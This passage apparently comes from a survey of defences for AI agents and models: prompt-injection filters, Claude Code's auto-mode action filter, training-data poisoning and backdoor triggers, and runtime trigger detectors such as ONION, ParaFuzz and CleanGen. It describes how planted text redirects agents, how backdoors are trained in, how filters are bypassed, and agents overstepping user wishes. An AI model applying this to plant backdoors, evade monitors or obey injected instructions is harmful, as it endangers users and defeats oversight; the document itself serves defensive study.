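*C*(*v*) = max *C*(*u*), *I*(*v*) = min *I*(*u*)

So a document that draws on one secret file is secret, and a decision that rests partly on an untrusted page is untrusted. Information may pass from *u* to *v* only if

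*C*(*u*) ≤ *C*(*v*) and *I*(*u*) ≥ *I*(*v*)

The check matters at points that already have their own label. Suppose a hotel page tells the Lisbon agent to email the guest list to a stranger. The decision to send the email has low integrity because it came from the page. If the registry requires high integrity for sending email, AgentArmor blocks the action, even if the page's wording seems innocent. But the agent also has to take the hotel's name and price from that page, so the labels must allow some uses of untrusted text and forbid others. AgentArmor can generate registry entries automatically, but its rules are mostly fixed in advance and may not suit a new kind of task.

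On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 72%. Averaged over nine kinds of attack on GPT-4o, some of them weak, the attack success rate fell from 28% to 4%. CaMeL stopped every attack in the same comparison but completed only 48% of tasks.

The small loss of usefulness applies only when nobody attacks. AgentArmor stops the whole task when it finds a violation, so anyone who can plant an obvious injection can stop the agent from working. Under attack, agents with AgentArmor completed 48% of tasks on average, and 28% under one of the stronger attacks. PromptArmor instead removes the planted text and lets the agent continue.

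The table compares the filters on AgentDojo. The studies used different models and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Filter | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier that stops the agent | 58% → 8% | 83% → 41% | 21% |
| Tool filter | 58% → 7% | 83% → 73% | 56% |
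| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1) | 55% → 0% | not measured | 72% |
| Sanitizer | 58% → 0% | 83% → 74% | 69% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58% → 0% | 83% → 58% | 59% |
| AgentArmor | 41% → 3% | 73% → 72% | 48% (average of nine attacks) |

AgentArmor ran in 20.9 seconds, compared with 11.2 for Progent, which restricts an agent's tools by a policy written for each task, and 46.7 for CaMeL. Building the graph took about 70% of the time and used 13,609 tokens, mostly to ask the language model what had influenced what. The label checks took about one second. An attacker can fool the system at the graph-building step, because the checks depend on the model's account of what caused each action.

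### When the user wants the agent to follow a file

In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. A filter that strips all instructions from tool results makes this task impossible, but one that allows them because the user asked for them also lets through anything an attacker has added.

To do better, the filter would have to identify which instructions the user meant to authorise. A tenant who says "follow the notice" presumably accepts a change in the rent but doesn't mean to email anyone a bank password. A new account number for the rent could be genuine or fraudulent, and the wording wouldn't show which.

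Most of AgentArmor's failures occurred when the planted command was in text that the user had told the agent to follow. In these cases, it detected only 40% of the successful attacks. Operators can forbid agents to follow instructions in files, which catches more attacks but also blocks many legitimate tasks.

In the survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, 34 of 41 published defences can't handle tasks in which the agent's next step properly depends on what it reads. Such tasks are common in real work, where programmers routinely tell agents to follow a project's setup guide. AgentDojo has few of them, so it overstates how well filters that ignore or remove context work. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and a newer set of tests, AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a filter that removes all such instructions should do badly.

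The survey's own tests, AgentPI, cover five ways a task can depend on context. The agent may have to follow a file, choose a tool, copy a detail such as an account number, decide between two courses of action, or find the cheapest of several options. Progent and another defence, Melon, almost always stopped attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool or abuse permission to follow a file. But neither did much better than no defence when the attack changed a detail or corrupted the agent's reasoning. If a planted line makes the Lisbon agent believe that the most expensive hotel is the cheapest, the agent still makes an ordinary booking with a tool it is allowed to use.

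### What these defences cost

Wang, Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 41 defences require computation beyond the agent's own. Most of the eight that don't only change the wording or layout of prompts. Eighteen defences call another language model, five use a small trained model, and three read the agent's activations with a probe. Ten of the 41 need a person to write a policy, approve a data transfer or do something similar.

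Their tests on GPT-4o-mini give some idea of the overhead. In the table, 100% is the level for an agent with no defence.

| Defence | How it works | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's request | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| Melon | Repeats steps with the user's request hidden and compares the actions | 192% | 213% | 155% |
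| Repeated request | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools that the task shouldn't need | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | Restricts tools by a policy written for the task | 79% | 104% | 111% |

The agent took less time with Progent than with no defence because Progent ended many tasks early. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even when nobody attacked it. Repeating the request added almost no overhead but gave little protection. None of the eight defences tested was secure, useful and fast at once.

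### A filter on actions in everyday use

Anthropic's Claude Code uses one of these defences outside the laboratory, an action filter that is part of its auto mode. Auto mode decides whether a command may run without asking the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first deployed permission system for AI programming agents.

The filter receives neither the agent's commentary nor the tool results. Withholding tool results is its main protection against prompt injection, because an instruction planted in them may take over the agent but never reaches the filter. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the filter doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user never requested. The drawback is that the filter can't determine where the agent got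 a detail, such as whether it looked up or invented the number of a job it tries to cancel.

Anthropic also tested the filter with other inputs. Showing it the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It caught the most when it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

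In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the filter missed 17% of cases involving an overeager agent, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. These cases involved no attacker, so the miss rate doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, where consent was less often in doubt.

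Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, which led the company to switch most individual and team users to auto mode from August. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the filter. Anthropic then gave the filter more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved filter caught about half of the ones it had previously missed. The same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the data ends up, so the extra context probably helped more than a larger model would have.

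Anthropic also compared the filter with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one permission request in each session with a command it considered clearly dangerous. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, but greater care would probably not close such a large gap.

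For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The filter accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it. A filter's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a similar permission check in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, cut attack success from 19% to 5.8%. Later in August, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger got past auto mode in 60–80% of a handful of runs.

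The filter uses a few extra tokens for each command it checks, and Anthropic has stopped charging most subscribers for them. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, though some of those blocks will have been correct. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to review more carefully when an agent asks about a few large decisions than when it asks about every command.

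## Screening training data against poisoning

The filters described so far check a trained model's inputs and outputs, but an attacker can also plant text in its training data. Most research assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. But in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested.

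### How many documents an attack needs

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team aimed to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

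The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught them to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

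*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents, in 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a small model call tools secretly. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of clean examples again mattered little, but this attack needed more poisoned examples than the one that produced gibberish.

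Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. They also did not test whether complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action, needs more poisoned documents. Further training on clean data did gradually weaken one of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German.

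Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered part of this a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the original training data of three small models, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor, which was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program, survived the clean training. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training text and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest did so on 13.1%.

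That took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer kind of trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, again counting any success in 32 attempts. This figure comes from a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but are probably too few to attack an agent reliably. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more for this kind of backdoor.

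### What a filter would have to catch

Suppose 250 documents are enough, and a filter removes each poisoned document with probability *r*, independently of the others. To get 250 documents through on average, the attacker has to plant

250 / (1 − *r*)

documents. A filter that removes 90% of the poison raises the number to 2,500, and one that removes 99% raises it to 25,000. This makes the attack harder, but a language model can write 25,000 documents cheaply, so the main obstacle is getting them into the data.

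False positives are also a problem at this scale. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a billion documents, it discards ten million good ones. If it also catches 2,250 of 2,500 poisoned documents, only about one flag in 4,400 is correct. Checking each flagged document for one minute would take a person more than 80 working years.

Discarding the flagged documents unread is more practical. The developer loses 1% of the data, and no user gets a needless refusal. A filter on training data can therefore be much stricter than a live one, as long as the model doesn't particularly need the discarded documents.

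But the assumption of independence is unrealistic, because poisoned documents from one attacker usually have something in common. A filter may therefore remove nearly all of them or almost none, depending on whether it detects the shared pattern. Many filters for training data are public, so an attacker can test documents against them before planting any.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text gets through the cleaning that developers already do. They simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, without touching any real site. Of 181,857 pages in a public web archive, 3.4% had comment sections. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Standard cleaning rules, which check such things as length, repetition, language and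 general quality, then kept 5.5% of the pages that carried them. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than the total suggests.

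The cleaning rules removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments, because most such pages fail the general checks. The rules were therefore not detecting the poison, and an attacker who could choose pages more likely to pass those checks would lose fewer documents.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural-looking poisoned text but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. False statements in ordinary prose, such as bad medical advice, are therefore more likely to survive than gibberish.

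The planted comments in this study praised one company over a rival. When they made up 0.1% of the training text, they shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, only 2.6 points of that shift remained, and larger models generally kept less of it than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a general preference but does little to remove a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to undo the effects of poisoned text that a filter missed.

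### What people can check by hand

Manual dataset control means people decide what a model learns from. They choose the sources, record where each item came from, read samples, write blocklists (lists of words or websites that exclude a document) and settle borderline cases. Whether this works depends mostly on the dataset's size.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, give an example of poisoning that screening should work against. They fine-tuned two small models to sort computer security alerts into harmless and malicious, using 1,000 artificial alerts. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice to the training data, all labelled harmless. After training on the combined set, both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test.

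The fine-tuned models' overall accuracy was 82.7%, compared with about 18% before fine-tuning, so a security team that looked only at this score would have thought the models had improved greatly. But a person could read all 1,100 alerts in a day or two, and anyone who sorted them by user would find 100 alerts about suspicious programs on one person's computer, all marked harmless.

Reading a random sample can also be enough to detect poisoning in a small dataset. The table gives the chance that 100 randomly chosen items include at least one poisoned item. The middle row uses numbers from another experiment, in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026).

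| Dataset | Poisoned items | Chance of finding at least one in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100 security alerts | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 5,140 mathematics examples | 100 | 86% |
| A billion web documents | 250 | 0.0025% |

Coming across a poisoned item helps only if the reader recognises it as poisoned. In the mathematics experiment, the poison was meant to make a model reveal other contributors' private data. The experiment tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language-model judge that rated the quality of each example. They mostly found none of the 100 poisoned items, and the best of them missed more than half. The experiment did not include human readers, who might have done better or worse.

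A small dataset also limits how many poisoned examples an attacker can plant. If an attack on an agent needs about 1,000 of them, as in *SilentCall*, and a filter removes 90%, the attacker has to submit about 10,000, which would be impossible to hide in a set meant to hold 3,000. An imperfect filter can therefore be enough for a small fine-tuning set, even though an equally good one would not protect a billion web pages.

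Manual control also requires access to the data. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, the security team downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned, so it never sees the mislabelled alerts. The team can only check who made the model and whether that person is trustworthy.

Records of where data came from, known as its provenance, are useful for the same reason. If a reader finds one poisoned example, the developer can use the record to remove everything else from that contributor, including items that look fine. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends combining such records with cryptographic signatures, which let a developer confirm that data came from a trusted source. However, a signature can't show that the source was honest or careful. The paper describes preventing poisoning at large scale as an open problem.

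Web pages make provenance harder to use because one page can have several authors. An article in a respected newspaper may be reliable, but strangers write the comments below it. Graf and colleagues suggest three rules that a machine could apply, since people can't read hundreds of millions of pages: treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that visitors have added.

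### Deep Ignorance: a filter for 410 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can set rules for a dataset of this size. Its filter was designed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, not poisoned data. Several leading developers had said they filtered training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

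The team built the filter from 24,453 scientific papers on risky topics, which experts had selected for an earlier project, and 66,360 papers on general biology. A language model read about 15,000 of the risky papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, it confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risks. The team kept a term only if risky papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

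A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of those terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training data, or about 35 million. On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of risky documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were risky. Risky documents made up about a third of that set and are much rarer on the web, so most of the 35 million were probably harmless.

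The second stage was a small classifier that checked the flagged documents and could clear harmless ones. The experts' examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam question. So the team had a language model rewrite the papers in other forms and label some ordinary web pages as extra examples. The team set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a document had to look almost certainly safe to be cleared.

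O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data. For one model, they discarded everything the blocklist flagged. For another, they did the same with the main training data but applied both filtering stages to a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

| | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist, with the classifier added at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
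| Removed from the main training data | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Removed from the final training data | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Risky biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Risky biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The last three rows are test scores. Guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests, so both filtered models did no better than chance on the harder one, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers. Their general scores barely changed, even though the filter had discarded millions of harmless documents.

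The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology, over 10,000 training steps, but the models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and modify, because their developers can't put a live filter in front of them.

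Using both stages on all the data would add only 0.83% to the computation used to train the model, about half of it for generating the classifier's training examples. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. A developer does this once, whereas a live filter adds computation to every request.

Domain knowledge was more expensive. The earlier project reportedly spent more than $200,000 on its expert datasets and tests, while the computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' main training runs was $476,000. A team without such a dataset would have to pay experts to build one for each dangerous subject.

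O'Brien and colleagues avoided the hardest borderline decisions by adopting the earlier project's definition of risky knowledge. Their blocklist includes "microcephaly", a birth defect, and "inactivated vaccine", so the strict version would discard a public health page that mentioned both. A developer of a medical model would have to decide whether to accept losing such pages.

The filter also can't stop a model from using dangerous information it receives later. When the test questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages, although a person with the same search tool could too.

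These results don't carry over well to poisoning. A model needs many documents to learn a scientific subject, so it learns little from the few that a filter misses, but as few as 250 may be enough to create a backdoor. If a filter caught 98% of poisoned documents, as the blocklist did with risky biology, an attacker could get 250 through by planting 12,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter against their attack would have to catch almost every poisoned document. The blocklist also worked because the team knew which subject to look for, whereas poisoned documents can be about anything.

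O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at keeping precise knowledge out of a model than at preventing general tendencies. Other researchers had found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate. A model can learn a tendency from many small hints, each too innocuous for a filter to remove.

### Poison with no suspicious examples

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one language model to admire a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers, such as a converted temperature or a sentence in the passive voice, looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. Other models fine-tuned on them still came to favour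 the target.

The researchers tested two levels of defence. A basic defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. An "oracle" defender knows both and has examples of what to look for. No real defender would know this much, so failure at this level is strong evidence against the type of filter being tested.

Both defenders could use word counts to flag examples containing words that were unusually common in the dataset, and could also ask a language model to judge each example. Neither method worked on any of the four main targets. Word counts flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of poisoned examples, the basic judge at most 1.2%, and the fully informed judge at most 5.8%. The basic filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of examples in a clean dataset, so they were hardly better than random guessing.

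The filters were good enough to catch other attacks. Both the word counts and the judge caught every poisoned example in an older attack that inserted a strange word into each one. The informed judge also caught every example in several subtler attacks, including harmless reconstructions of two attacks that hide information in a code.

Another defence had a language model paraphrase every answer in the dataset. The defender doesn't need to find the poison, and paraphrasing should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording. After training on the defended data, GPT-4.1 was asked for its favourite in a category, such as religion or country. The table shows how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

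| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove 10% at random | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Word counts, basic | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% |
| Word counts, oracle | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| Judge, oracle | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Paraphrase everything | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of about ten points mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of even the strongest defences marginal. That seems too harsh on paraphrasing, which reduced the rate for all four targets. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing helps in some cases, but a developer couldn't rely on it.

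Five more defences, tested only on GPT-4.1 mini, did little better. Four converted each example into numbers representing its meaning and looked for unusual groups or outliers. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. It removed the preference for Stalin completely, but the model still named the other three targets between 34% and 56% of the time.

The attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Two sets that were each 40% poisoned worked about equally well, though one had 5,000 examples and the other 10,000. In the main tests, all the data came from the biased model, and a version with a backdoor used half poisoned and half clean data. The supplier of a whole fine-tuning set could therefore make this attack work, but a stranger who can add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset probably couldn't.

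Clean data therefore helps against Phantom Transfer but did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A developer can weaken a hidden preference by taking fine-tuning data from several independent suppliers, so that none provides most of it. More suppliers also give an attacker more ways to plant a few hundred documents, but those documents have to train the model to respond unusually to a trigger, which gives a filter more to detect.

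### Filtering by how hard an example is to learn

A filter can judge an example by how hard it is to learn, rather than by its content. This difficulty is measured by the loss, or the model's training error on that example. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones, so a developer could train for a while and then discard the examples with the highest loss.

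Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tried this against an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group of people. Of their 10,000 training examples, 100 were poisoned. Discarding the 5,000 with the highest loss removed only 48 of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding 5,000 at random would, along with about 4,950 good ones.

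Al Mamun and colleagues think the method failed because safety training had already taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, so learning to refuse a few more was easy. High loss may still reveal poison that teaches something new, such as producing gibberish after a trigger, but it is a poor indicator of attacks that extend behaviour the developer wanted.

### Why checking each example fails

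A filter that discards individual examples needs some evidence of poisoning in each one. In Phantom Transfer, most of that evidence seems to be spread across the whole dataset. Suppose a neutral model uses a certain phrase in 50% of its answers and a pro-British model uses it in 52%. A single answer containing the phrase gives almost no evidence of which model wrote it. But in 52,000 answers, the phrase would appear about 1,040 more times than expected from the neutral model, while chance would typically cause a difference of about 114.

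Training combines small adjustments from all the examples, so a model can learn a pattern that is invisible in any one of them. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models already associate subtle features of wording with particular people, countries and religions, and that the poisoned answers strengthen those associations. This would explain why the attack transfers between models from different companies and partly survives paraphrasing. It would also explain why answers to open-ended requests, which leave more room for style, transmitted the preference better than answers to factual ones. They have not identified the features responsible.

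A defender could in principle compare the whole dataset with a clean one of the same kind, but would need to have such a dataset and know what to measure. Even then, the comparison would show only that the dataset is skewed in some direction. It wouldn't identify which answers to delete, because almost any of them could have come from an honest model. The developer would have to reject the whole dataset, so its source again matters more than its contents.

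Human reviewers might notice something that the automated filters missed. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test human reviewers. A reviewer who knew the target would look for the same things as the informed judge, so there is little reason to expect much better results.

### Checking the source and the finished model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on the dataset as a whole, and audits of the trained model. In their audits, asking the model about its preferences raised suspicion every time for the ordinary version of the attack, but also 30% of the time for a clean model. It worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. They think methods that read a model's activations are more promising, such as comparing the activations before and after fine-tuning.

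Hu and colleagues also recommend trusted sources, but they doubt that any developer can guarantee clean data at the scale of the web, and consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent eventually has to issue the harmful command, and an action filter can block that command even if the reason for it is unknown. This works against a backdoor that makes the agent download a malicious program. It offers much less protection against one that makes the agent favour a company, because that preference might only affect choices between suppliers the user would have accepted anyway.

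## Catching backdoor triggers while the model runs

A company that downloads a finished model never sees its training data, and even screening that data can miss poison. The model may therefore already have a backdoor whose trigger the operator doesn't know. A filter can still try to remove the trigger from the input before it reaches the model, or look for answers and actions that only a trigger would explain.

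### ONION: deleting words that don't fit

Most early attacks used a stray word or sentence as the trigger and inserted it into otherwise normal text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, built a filter that finds such words by their effect on perplexity. If a language model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

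A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. ONION deletes each word in turn and gives it the score

*f*ᵢ = (perplexity of the whole text) − (perplexity without word *i*)

Take the invented sentence "The staff were mn very friendly", where "mn" is the trigger. Suppose the language model gives "mn" a probability of one in a million, "very" one in 100 because it follows nonsense, and the other four words one in 20 each. The perplexity of the whole sentence is

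(20⁴ × 1,000,000 × 100)^(1/6) ≈ 159

Without "mn", "very" also has a normal word's probability of one in 20, and the perplexity drops to 20. The score for "mn" is therefore 139. Deleting "friendly" instead raises the perplexity to about 240, because the nonsense makes up a larger share of the shorter sentence, so "friendly" scores −81. With a threshold of 50, ONION deletes only "mn", and the backdoored model receives a harmless sentence.

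Qi and colleagues tested ONION on small models that sorted film reviews, tweets and news articles into categories. Attack success fell by an average of 56 percentage points, while accuracy on normal texts fell by about one point. On film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, attack success against the language model BERT fell from 100% to 38%. ONION missed the trigger in 24% of those reviews, and the attack worked on all of them. When ONION removed the trigger, the attack still counted as successful 18% of the time. Some of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes, because BERT also misjudged about 9% of normal reviews.

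ONION can also catch triggers made of common words. When attackers inserted such words at random places in news articles, ONION cut the attack's success against BERT from 100% to about 13%. Whole inserted sentences were harder to remove, presumably because their words fit well together, and that attack still worked 76% of the time on film reviews.

ONION is much less useful if the trigger fits naturally in the text. If "friendly" were the trigger in "The staff were very friendly", its score would be close to zero, like that of every other word. If the trigger is a writing style or a circumstance, such as a certain date or type of file, there is no single word to delete.

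False positives would also matter more in an agent. ONION wrongly deleted an average of 0.63 words from each normal film review, mostly rare ones. A review usually keeps its meaning without one rare word, but in a request to an agent, the rare word may be a detail the agent needs, such as the name of a hotel to book.

The amount of computation depends on the length of the text, because ONION recalculates perplexity for every word it deletes. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a version that uses the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters. By a rough calculation, checking a 20-word sentence this way takes about a third of the computation that a model with seven billion parameters uses to process it. For a 1,000-word passage, the check takes about 17 times as much computation as the larger model uses. Checking each sentence separately would take far less.

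### ParaFuzz: rewording the input

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) base *ParaFuzz* on the idea that a model's answer should depend on what a text means. Their filter has ChatGPT reword the text, gives both versions to the suspect model and flags the text if the answers differ. For example, if the model rates a film review written in biblical style as positive but the reworded version as negative, the original probably contains a trigger.

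Asking ChatGPT to paraphrase didn't work well, because it often swapped a few words and kept the trigger. Yan and colleagues therefore searched for better instructions with fuzzing, which programmers use to find bugs by trying many altered inputs. The search starts with a simple instruction, changes its words or structure, and keeps versions that expose more poisoned examples. Since the defender doesn't know the real trigger, another program first creates artificial ones for testing the instructions. Some of the best instructions were odd, such as one asking for text "gossiping like a school girl", which removed the biblical style.

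The table compares the two filters by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are actually poisoned with the share of poisoned texts that the filter catches. A perfect filter scores 100%.

| Trigger | ONION | ParaFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted characters, words or phrases (average of 24 models) | 84% | 91% |
| One inserted word, with a stealthier method of attack | 94% | 93% |
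| Writing style | 58% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 10% | 78% |

ParaFuzz has a small advantage on inserted-word triggers but a very large one on style and structure triggers. Its search for instructions matters a great deal for style and structure, where the best of three instructions written by people scored 72% and 43%, respectively.

The search took about 144 minutes, but the defender needs to run it only once per model. After that, rewording each text took about three seconds, and the suspect model had to process each text twice. This would be tolerable for an email filter but slow for an agent that reads dozens of pages.

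It is also harder to tell whether an agent's answer has changed, because an agent can do the same task in many legitimate ways, whereas a model that sorts reviews has only two possible answers. ParaFuzz's precision on style triggers was 91%, so if half the test texts were poisoned, it wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the clean ones. Triggers are far rarer in real inputs, so most flags would be wrong.

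### CleanGen: comparing the output with another model

A filter can also ignore the trigger and watch what the model writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, noticed that a triggered backdoor makes a model unusually confident in the words the attacker wants. Their filter compares the suspect model with a second one, the reference model. For each token, it computes

*s* = (probability from the suspect model) / (probability from the reference model)

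If the ratio *s* is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. Suppose the suspect model gives a brand name a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gives it 0.3, the ratio is 3 and CleanGen keeps the name. If the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 and CleanGen replaces it. Since no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 0.05.

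CleanGen cut the success rates of five backdoor attacks on seven-billion-parameter models from 20–77% to 0–3%. One of the attacks made the model favour a brand, a bias that is hard to recognise in any single answer. The models' helpfulness scores hardly changed, and CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when there was no trigger.

Each token took 1.3 times as long on average, and between 1.19 and 1.5 times depending on the attack. The delay is this small partly because the reference model checks four tokens at once. The operator also needs enough memory to run a second model.

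The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one, and it can even have a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. That condition may be hard to verify when many models train on the same web pages. If the reference model is much weaker, it may also assign a very low probability to a correct but specialised answer, and CleanGen would then replace good words with worse ones.

### When the model is part of an agent

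An agent can encounter a trigger in more places than a model used on its own can. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, notes that a compromised model, skill or memory entry can stay dormant until a particular prompt, context or tool use activates it. In the Lisbon booking, a phrase on a hotel page might make the agent leak the guest list while still booking the right rooms.

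*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that enter through an agent's planning, memory and tools, and found that memory was usually the most vulnerable. On agents built on GPT models, attacks through memory succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 44% for attacks through planning. On agents built on Claude, the rates were 55% and 10%. One attack on a programming agent succeeded 88% of the time, but the agent still completed 76% of its tasks, compared with 78% without the attack.

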